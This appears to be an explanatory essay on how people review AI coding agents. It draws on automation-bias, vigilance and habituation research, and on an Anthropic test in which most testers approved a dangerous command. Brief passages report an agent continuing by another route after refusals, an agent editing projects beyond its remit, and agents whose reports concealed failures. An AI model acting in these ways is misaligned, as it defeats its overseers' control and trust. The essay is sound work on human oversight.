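# Trust scores, polished dashboards and complacency in the review of AI agents

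## What reviewers of AI agents see, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Its reviewer is the person who approves, rejects or inspects those actions. Reviewers rarely read everything an agent did. They usually work from something shorter, such as a plan, a request to approve one command, a summary, a list of passed tests or a coloured risk rating, and use it to decide whether to look more closely.

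The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, because agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully check them. It is a position paper. Direct evidence on how people review agents is still recent, and much of it comes from interviews and surveys of software developers. The terms used to describe the problems are older and come largely from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment.

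### Where a reviewer can look

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to clean up a repository, the folder that holds a program's code and change history. The agent is supposed to delete unused files, update old libraries and make sure the program's tests still pass. It makes one mistake, deleting a small script that looks abandoned but that a server runs every night to make backups. Where could the developer have noticed the mistake?

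The plan is the first thing a reviewer can check. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a developer can ask for a plan before any work begins. The agent then reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the developer approves. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent carry on automatically, approve it but check each edit by hand, or send it back for changes. A plan shows everything the agent intends to do while it is still easy to change course. But most people would accept a line like "remove unused scripts", and the agent may not yet have worked out which scripts to remove. The agent may also depart from a plan after it is approved. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers,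 several of whom treated the plan as a faithful stand-in for the work.

Once the work starts, the developer may see approval prompts, which are requests for a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. In its Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The prompt is very useful because it shows the exact command just before it runs, but even an exact command can be uninformative. For example, if the agent proposes to delete everything in a folder called "old" using a wildcard (a symbol that stands for any file name), the command may not include the name of the backup script in that folder.

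The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives five questions to ask before approving a command:

- Which files, account or machine does it touch?
- Does it name its target, or use a broad wildcard?
- Can someone undo it?
- Could it expose a password or key in its output?
- Could a read-only command get the same information first?

The wording of a command often settles only some of these questions. The deletion can be undone only if the repository's history holds a copy of the script, and the developer has to know or check whether it does.

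For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle such requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). These answers are self-reported, so the 48% is probably too high. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

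Many developers no longer see most of these prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode an automated monitor, in this case a second AI model, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. By late November the documentation listed auto mode as the usual starting mode for terminal sessions on every subscription plan. Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval if the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the monitor allows the agent to delete the backup script, the developer sees no request.

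In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic defends the change partly by noting that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. It interprets the gap as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may well be right, but the two figures do not prove it. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, while a developer can reject a safe plan simply to have the work done differently.

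Between prompts, reviewers can look at the trace, which records the agent's steps, stated reasons and results. The deletion is recorded there, among everything else the agent did. Two thirds of the 115 practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they check traces or logs. Yet 42% of those who answered the later questions said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's stated reasoning because they lack time, are tired or find there is too much of it. More than half also wanted permanent logs of what agents do. People can want a full record and still not read it, so showing them more information does not by itself make them check more. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent live, though they mostly gave their agents small jobs, where watching matters less.

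When the agent finishes, the developer typically gets its summary, the test results and a "diff", which is a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after. The summary might read "Removed 14 unused files; all tests pass." The tests pass because none of them covers the nightly backup. The diff includes the deleted script, but a reviewer may not scroll far enough to see it. A diff of the repository also omits anything that changed no file in it, such as what the agent read, what it sent over the network and what it altered elsewhere on the machine. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and finding that it had changed other projects too. The summary is even weaker evidence than the diff because the agent under review wrote it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

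A manager responsible for hundreds of agents sees their work much less directly. Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI, a product in preview, lists an organisation's agents in one inventory, alongside risk summaries, trend charts and recommended steps. The manager can see which agents exist and which of them handle sensitive data, which no single diff shows. To find out what one agent did, the manager has to select it and then open an activity log in another Microsoft product. Microsoft describes that log as covering activity that involves sensitive or labelled content, so the deletion of an ordinary backup script would probably not appear there. Dashboards can also reduce an agent to a trust score, a single number, grade or colour meant to sum up how safe or reliable the agent is. A risk score is the same thing on a reversed scale.

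These gaps extend beyond two vendors. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizable shortcomings in usability, transparency and user control.

### Complacency and bias

The developer in the example had several chances to find the deleted script. Two terms describe why a person might pass them all up.

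Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, so that failures get through. A developer who skims the diff of a throwaway prototype may be checking it enough, since its failures would do little harm. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency either. A reviewer could read every line of a diff and see that a script was deleted, but not know that a server depends on it.

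Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline pilots, describe automation bias as the use of automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching for information. A green tick is such a cue, and so is an agent's remark that a file is unused. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, though researchers mostly treated the two separately for decades. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) tries to explain both through attention.

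Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which the psychologist Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments that included simulated flight tasks. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In the repository, the monitor blocks nothing and the tests pass, so the developer never opens the list of deleted files. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated recommendation without verifying it, or in spite of evidence against it. In the same repository, the developer pauses over the backup script, but agrees when the agent recommends deleting it, without searching for anything that uses it.

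People need different help with omission errors than with commission errors. To prevent omission errors, an interface has to give people some reason to look where no alarm has sounded. With commission errors, the person is already looking but lacks independent evidence to check the recommendation against.

### Trust and reliance

The developer may have trusted the agent too much, but trusting an agent is different from relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent (here, a machine or another person) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's work or leaving the diff unopened. In this account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action only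 as far as circumstances allow.

Circumstances often affect how much reviewers rely on an agent, regardless of how much they trust it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something and therefore reading nothing, only testing whether it worked. The same person said that trusting the tool did not mean that it does what it claims. This practitioner relied heavily on the tool despite rather guarded trust in it, so a questionnaire asking reviewers how much they trust an agent cannot establish which errors they would catch.

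Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also require resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. This matters a great deal for agents. An agent might be nearly always right about renaming files but often wrong about which scripts are still in use. A developer with the same fairly high trust in both could have the right level of trust on average and would still accept the agent's mistaken claim that a backup script is unused. Calibrated trust therefore rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand.

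When calibration fails, a reviewer can over-rely on automation by accepting a wrong output, or under-rely on it by rejecting a correct one. Under-reliance is a problem too, because a developer who refuses every deletion keeps the backup script but never gets a clean repository.

### Counting what reviewers catch

Each action that a reviewer judges ends in one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer stops the action | Reviewer lets it through |
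|---|---|---|
| **Action is bad** | Catch | Miss (over-reliance) |
| **Action is good** | False alarm (under-reliance) | Correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops, calculated as catches divided by catches plus misses. The false alarm rate is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly stops, calculated as false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct approvals. Neither rate is much use alone. For example, a reviewer who stops every action has a catch rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

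Simpler measures, such as approval rate and overall accuracy, can mislead badly when bad actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. One reviewer stops all 20 bad actions and 10 good ones, for a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of about 1%. Another stops 30 good actions and no bad ones, for a catch rate of 0%. Both have approved 97% of the actions, the same share that Anthropic reported for its users, so you can tell almost nothing about the catch rate from the approval rate alone. Overall accuracy is hardly a better guide, because a third reviewer who approves all 1,000 actions without reading them is right 98% of the time.

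### Does presentation matter?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes automation bias as a problem that persists with new AI tools. In aviation and monitoring work, people overlooked problems that automation had failed to flag and followed its wrong advice. There is also evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

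Bengio and colleagues also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The effort result is more useful here, because designers can change how much effort a correction takes but can do little about people's general attitudes. However, labelling data is very different from supervising an agent through hours of work, and whether the findings apply there needs testing.

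Developers' own accounts fit the idea that task and accountability matter. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line, because coworkers make decisions that rely on that developer knowing how the code works. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Neither account isolates the effect of the interface, and ordinary experience with a product rarely can. When a company releases a better agent and a new dashboard together, incidents may fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes, even if reviewers catch no larger share of them.

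The question is therefore whether changing the presentation changes what reviewers catch when the agent and its errors stay the same. In the repository case, would a developer who misses the backup script on one screen find it on another, without also starting to refuse the deletions that were fine?

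## Why people stop checking reliable automation

Researchers were studying why people miss the failures of automated systems decades before there were AI agents to review. In the best-known experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system did part of the work, and researchers counted how many of the system's failures the participants noticed. The results suggest that participants missed many failures because they were busy with other tasks, and that their stated trust in the system explains less than one might expect.

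### Attention and the gauges

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did two tasks by hand, tracking a target and managing fuel. An automatic system did a third, watching the engine gauges for malfunctions. It missed some malfunctions, and participants were supposed to step in when that happened.

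The experimenters varied the system's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

Some people in the constant condition had a system that was consistently poor, so automation may not have to be excellent before people stop watching it. Steadiness also seems to matter, because when a system behaves the same way for an hour, people have little reason to reconsider how closely they watch it.

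When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. The difference was that no manual task competed for their attention. They could evidently see the failures and knew what to do about them. Boredom is not a good explanation for the misses, since only watching gauges is surely duller than doing a manual task as well.

The automation in that experiment failed many times, whereas good automation rarely fails. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the system fail only once in a session. Many participants missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. This is closer to supervising a good coding agent, which may make its one bad deletion after hours of faultless work.

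Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) measured attention directly by recording the eye movements of air traffic controllers who used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to predict a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who spotted it.

Putting the evidence where people are already looking does not guarantee that they will notice a problem. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) superimposed the automated gauge task on the manual task, and participants still missed failures even though the gauges were in view while they worked. People can look straight at something and fail to take it in. A developer may likewise scroll past the name of a deleted backup script while thinking about whether the tests pass.

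These results are probably too optimistic for agents, because an agent's error can be harder to recognize than a gauge failure. A needle in a red zone is obvious to anyone who pays attention to it, but deleting the backup script can look harmless even to someone who reads the script's name. A reviewer with no other task might catch nearly every gauge failure and still miss that deletion.

### Silent aids and wrong advice

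The gauge experiments could not show whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka also describes in the report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and had to press the right button for each event. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments never were.

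The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%), although both groups saw the same events on the same screen. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

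Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. People are better off with the aid if the events it misses are ordinary ones. But if an automated monitor stops most routine mistakes and misses unusual, destructive ones, a reviewer who relies on it could allow more damage even while making fewer errors.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. Printing "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must check every one. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation didn't help them catch events that the aid failed to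 announce.

In the experiment with pairs, the second student also had a stack of multiplication problems to do, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. If attention is what limits checking, the result is weak evidence about how much a second approver with no other work would help a company.

We also cannot tell from counting button presses whether the students failed to look at the instruments or looked and believed the aid anyway. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call it weak automation bias when someone follows a cue without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, and strong automation bias when someone knows of the evidence and follows the cue regardless. They think the weak kind resembles complacency. An interface that shows the evidence more clearly could help a person who never looked, but someone who saw it and still followed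 the cue needs a reason to give it more weight.

### Doctors and decision aids

Medical studies usually concern advice about a single case, which is more like reviewing one proposed command than watching gauges. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) pooled four studies that compared clinicians given wrong automated advice with clinicians who had no such advice. The first group made errors in 231 of 427 cases (54%) and the second in 172 of 407 (42%). Wrong advice raised the risk of an error by an estimated 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

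Many of those clinicians would have been wrong without help, so the increase is smaller than Skitka's figures might suggest. Goddard regards switching as the clearest measure, meaning how often someone had the right answer, saw the advice and changed to a wrong one. In four studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The same systems also helped people correct wrong answers. In one of the four studies, clinicians were right 29% of the time before using the system and 50% afterwards, even though they switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases. Few of the studies reported how accurate the system was, so we can't tell from them how errors rise with reliability.

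*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert. They also acted on clinically wrong alerts (commission errors), at rates between 52% and 66% depending on the condition. Interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference, though one would expect them to if errors depended on how stretched people were. When the alerts were right, prescribing errors fell sharply. In a follow-up, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants checked prescriptions less when they had the software's help, and that when the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors.

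Something similar happens with AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Long experience gave only partial protection, as the figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the higher figures include any help from correct ones. The system was also wrong much more often than a hospital would presumably accept.

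The radiologists had only one task to do. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 systematic review also found automation bias among people doing a single task, if verifying the automation's output was complicated enough. So the near-perfect detection that Parasuraman and colleagues saw in people with no other task may hold only where checking is easy. Giving an agent's reviewer a quiet room and no other duties would probably help, but a 2,000-line diff would still be hard to check.

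Earlier reviews of automation bias mostly dealt with traditional decision aids, so Conti and Romeo (2025) reviewed it in people who work with AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model helped them diagnose. Their task was closer to reviewing an agent than working in a simulated cockpit is, though they received advice rather than supervising a series of actions.

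People may also follow advice too readily whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which people made decisions about teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the third study, civil servants followed the algorithm less than the expert. These results count against the idea that machines have a special authority, but they count less against the worry that reviewers will miss an agent's errors, because reviewers can miss an error whether or not they would have missed it in a colleague's work.

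### A model built on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute attention. How much attention people give the automation depends on how inclined they are to leave things to machines, on the situation (above all, how much other work there is), and on how reliable and consistent the automation has been.

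In their model, a busy person whose system has worked well starts to check less of the underlying evidence, or to check it without much thought. Usually the system is right, so the person saves effort without anything bad happening, and checks a little less next time. If the system is wrong and they notice the consequences, they become more careful again. But reliable automation gives people many chances to learn to check less and few to learn to check more. A developer may approve hundreds of actions without incident before an agent deletes something that matters.

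The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, because explaining the errors did reduce one of them by about a third. (Letting people experience failures during training is a separate remedy from warning them.)

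Mitchell and colleagues claim that, with AI agents too, "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, supervising erodes the skill and familiarity it requires, which leaves people least prepared for the rare events where they are most needed. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The flight simulations lasted a few hours at most, so they can show that attention drifts but provide very little evidence about skills that might fade over months.

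Parasuraman and Manzey found that reported trust only weakly predicts poor monitoring. This is awkward for the model, since if people neglect automation because they trust it, those who report more trust should monitor it worse. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid announced 94% of events. Students guessed on average that it announced 81%, yet they still missed 41% of the events on which it was silent. The average student therefore relied on the aid too much despite having, by Lee and See's definition, too little trust in it.

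Within the group, errors were more closely related to a different answer. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, but those correlations were weaker, between 0.28 and 0.44 in size. The direction of that relationship is somewhat uncertain, because Skitka's discussion reports the opposite of the results table. The analysis also included only 39 students, who filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may just have been describing what they had done.

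Goddard reads the literature differently and calls trust possibly the strongest driver of over-reliance. The two views may be compatible if trust plays a different role in different tasks. A doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a system's suggestion has to choose between them, and how much the doctor trusts the system relative to their own judgement is bound to matter. A pilot flying while a system monitors the gauges may never face such a choice. Reviewing agents involves both situations, because reviewers have to answer approval prompts but can leave a trace unopened without ever deciding to. A survey of reviewers' trust would therefore probably be more useful for understanding how they answer prompts than for understanding what they never look at.

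### Is complacency just a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, argued in 2004 that complacency is a folk model, meaning an everyday label presented as an explanation. For example, investigators might say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, when their only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. This kind of explanation can fit any accident, so no accident could count as evidence against it.

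Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure a group of such concepts, including trust in automation, separately from the failures they are meant to explain, and can use them to make predictions that might turn out false. The experiments above support that reply. Researchers can record how often someone looks at a radar screen before they know whether that person will miss anything. The attention account also predicts that people will catch more failures if they have no manual tasks to do, and the gauge experiment could easily have shown otherwise.

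The account also works without treating complacency as a character flaw. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and occasionally handing control back to the operator. The model has no motives, so laziness cannot explain its results.

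Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint still applies to many incident reports. If an agent wipes a database and the company concludes that the reviewer was complacent, that explains nothing unless someone has also established how much the reviewer checked, what else they had to do at the time and whether a reasonable amount of checking would have revealed the problem.

### When skipping a check makes sense

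Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that rarely checking a very reliable system may be optimal. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on aviation safety). Someone with several instruments to watch can look at only one at a time, so even the best possible pattern of looking will miss some failures. To show that a person was complacent, you would first have to work out how often they should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

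The same reasoning applies to a single decision about whether to check an agent's work. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the check would spot it, L is the loss that spotting it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 contains an error, that a check takes one minute and spots half of all errors, and that an error takes 120 minutes to repair. The check then saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.06 minutes on average, far less than the minute it takes, so the developer is right to skip it. If the error instead destroys the only backups and takes 10,000 minutes to recover from, the same check saves five minutes on average, and skipping it is a mistake even though the agent is just as reliable. Checking saves more time than it takes once the loss from an error exceeds 2,000 minutes,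 or about 33 hours.

So a reviewer who reads almost nothing might be acting sensibly, but the calculation is easy to get wrong. If an agent gets one deletion in 20 wrong and is almost never wrong about anything else, its overall error rate could still be one in 1,000. Checking its deletions would then save three minutes for every minute spent, even with the smaller loss, but a reviewer who knows only the overall rate would skip those checks.

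Reviewers also have to estimate p from experience, which misleads them when errors take time to surface. After the developer approves the deletion of the backup script, the repository seems to work as well as before. Until someone needs a backup, the approval looks like another case where checking would have wasted time.

*A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* applies a calculation of this general kind to the flight simulation. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks and finds the one with the lowest penalty, which was the same however reliable the automation was. In previously published data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, so they were not behaving optimally. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency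 should have made it less efficient. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore partly holds. People did fall short of the best strategy in that simulation, but complacency may not be the reason.

The formula so far applies when the person who does the check also bears the loss, but often someone else does. A contractor who approves an agent's changes spends their own time on checking, while the client or the client's customers lose the data. If the reviewer bears only a share s of the loss, checking is worth their time only when p × d × s × L > c. If a reviewer would bear 5% of the 10,000-minute loss, a one-minute check saves them 15 seconds on average, so they skip it, although it would save everyone five minutes in total. They would have to bear a fifth of the loss for the check to save them as much time as it takes.

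This reviewer would check too little even with full attention and well-calibrated trust. A clearer display would help only if it made the check quicker or more likely to find the error. The company could also make the reviewer answer for more of the loss, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Goddard cites two studies in which holding people accountable made them more vigilant. In a third, it had no effect, although people who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

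## Approving a long run of mostly safe actions

An approval prompt is harder to overlook than a gauge because it stops the agent until somebody answers, but people can answer without reading it. A developer who has approved 60 harmless commands in an afternoon has been reviewing for hours, expects the next command to be harmless, and has seen the same box 60 times. Psychologists have studied these conditions for decades as long watches, rare targets and repeated stimuli, mostly in people who weren't working with AI. In an experiment on approval prompts that Anthropic published in August 2026, most people approved a dangerous command, though it is less clear how much repetition contributed.

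### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more signals as their watches went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double steps of the pointer. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and in later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

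*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on the decline in vigilance. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive did not help, just as Skitka's "Verify" labels did not help the students in the flight simulator.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. People might become worse at telling signals from everything else, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they might want stronger evidence before they report a signal, which is a stricter criterion and also reduces false alarms. Klein and Feltmate find that the criterion often becomes stricter. They are less sure about sensitivity, because many of these tasks produce almost no false alarms. The number of false alarms then can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion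 looks like lost sensitivity in the statistics. Periods when people stop looking can also look like lost sensitivity.

These explanations have different implications for live monitoring and approval prompts. If a developer watching an agent live stops looking for a minute, the agent keeps working and the developer misses what it does. A prompt stays open until the developer answers, so a lapse in attention may only delay the answer. A stricter criterion for objecting would affect prompts too, since the developer might read the command and still approve it because it didn't look alarming enough.

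People also detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. So an agent that asks for permission every few seconds may be harder to review than an equally reliable one that asks every few minutes.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it with driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms.

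Some of the misses come from answering too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for a tool among other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed only 10% of the rare tools after corrections. Apparently they had noticed many of the tools but had already pressed the usual key.

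If a developer notices a problem a moment after approving a command, the command may have already run. But people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per display on average, so the result is more relevant to developers who click through prompts than to those who spend a minute on each. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it applied to radiologists, who take 30 to 90 seconds over a scan. Later researchers did find a low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

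*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80) but showed no reliable loss of sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the estimate. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of agents get a crude version of this feedback, because after nearly every approval the agent carries on and nothing seems to go wrong.

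A stricter criterion can be sensible. In signal detection theory, the mathematical account of such decisions, a reviewer who wants to keep total losses low should stop an action when

R > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

where R is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the action were bad than if it were good, p is the share of actions that are bad, F is the cost of wrongly stopping a good action, and M is the cost of missing a bad one. If half of all actions are bad and the two mistakes cost the same, R only has to exceed 1. If 1% are bad, it has to exceed 99. A reviewer who becomes harder to alarm is then adapting correctly.

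However, if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the threshold is back at 1. Refusing a safe deletion might delay a developer by a minute, while approving the wrong one could set them back days, so the developer should refuse on quite weak suspicion. People may adjust to how rare bad actions are without accounting for how much damage they do.

People also seem to adjust to the rarity of each target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who has learned to spot an agent's usual mistakes could still often miss unusual ones.

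Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, rare targets and long watches both cause misses partly because people's minds wander.

All of these participants were looking for something in a picture. A command is often a single line, and the hard part is understanding what it would do, so the effect may not be the same size for approval prompts.

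### Familiar prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. Someone who has dismissed the same warning many times may come to recognise the box and dismiss it without reading the text, even if the text has completely changed. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

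Prompts that tell people little probably make them more complacent, since reading such prompts seldom helps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. These reports can't show how often prompts work, because people rarely file a report when a prompt prevents damage.

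In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents to public projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

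Yu and colleagues think that habituation fits this pattern better than a justified increase in trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since reviewers who find fewer faults write fewer comments, however closely they read. The agents may well have improved during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approval rose with the number of agent changes a person had reviewed and hardly at all with the date, which is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

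### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

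Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often a tester and the monitor disagreed, so the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
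| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, or about 5%. Requiring their approval for every command it allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, as research on repetition would predict. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. But if testers had kept up their early rate throughout, the overall refusal rate would still have been only about 17% instead of 13.6%, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have arrived with habits from months of approving prompts at work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what it did.

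The drop from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random, or how many testers had answered 50 prompts before seeing it. Those who had may have clicked fastest from the start, and tasks late in a long session may have differed from earlier ones.

### What the 13.6% can and cannot show

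With more than 1,000 testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger doubt is that the testers were not in their own codebases and had no files of their own to lose, so they had little reason to spend a minute on a prompt. The same person might be far more careful with a company's database. But most people are probably more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated, so people could also be less careful in real use.

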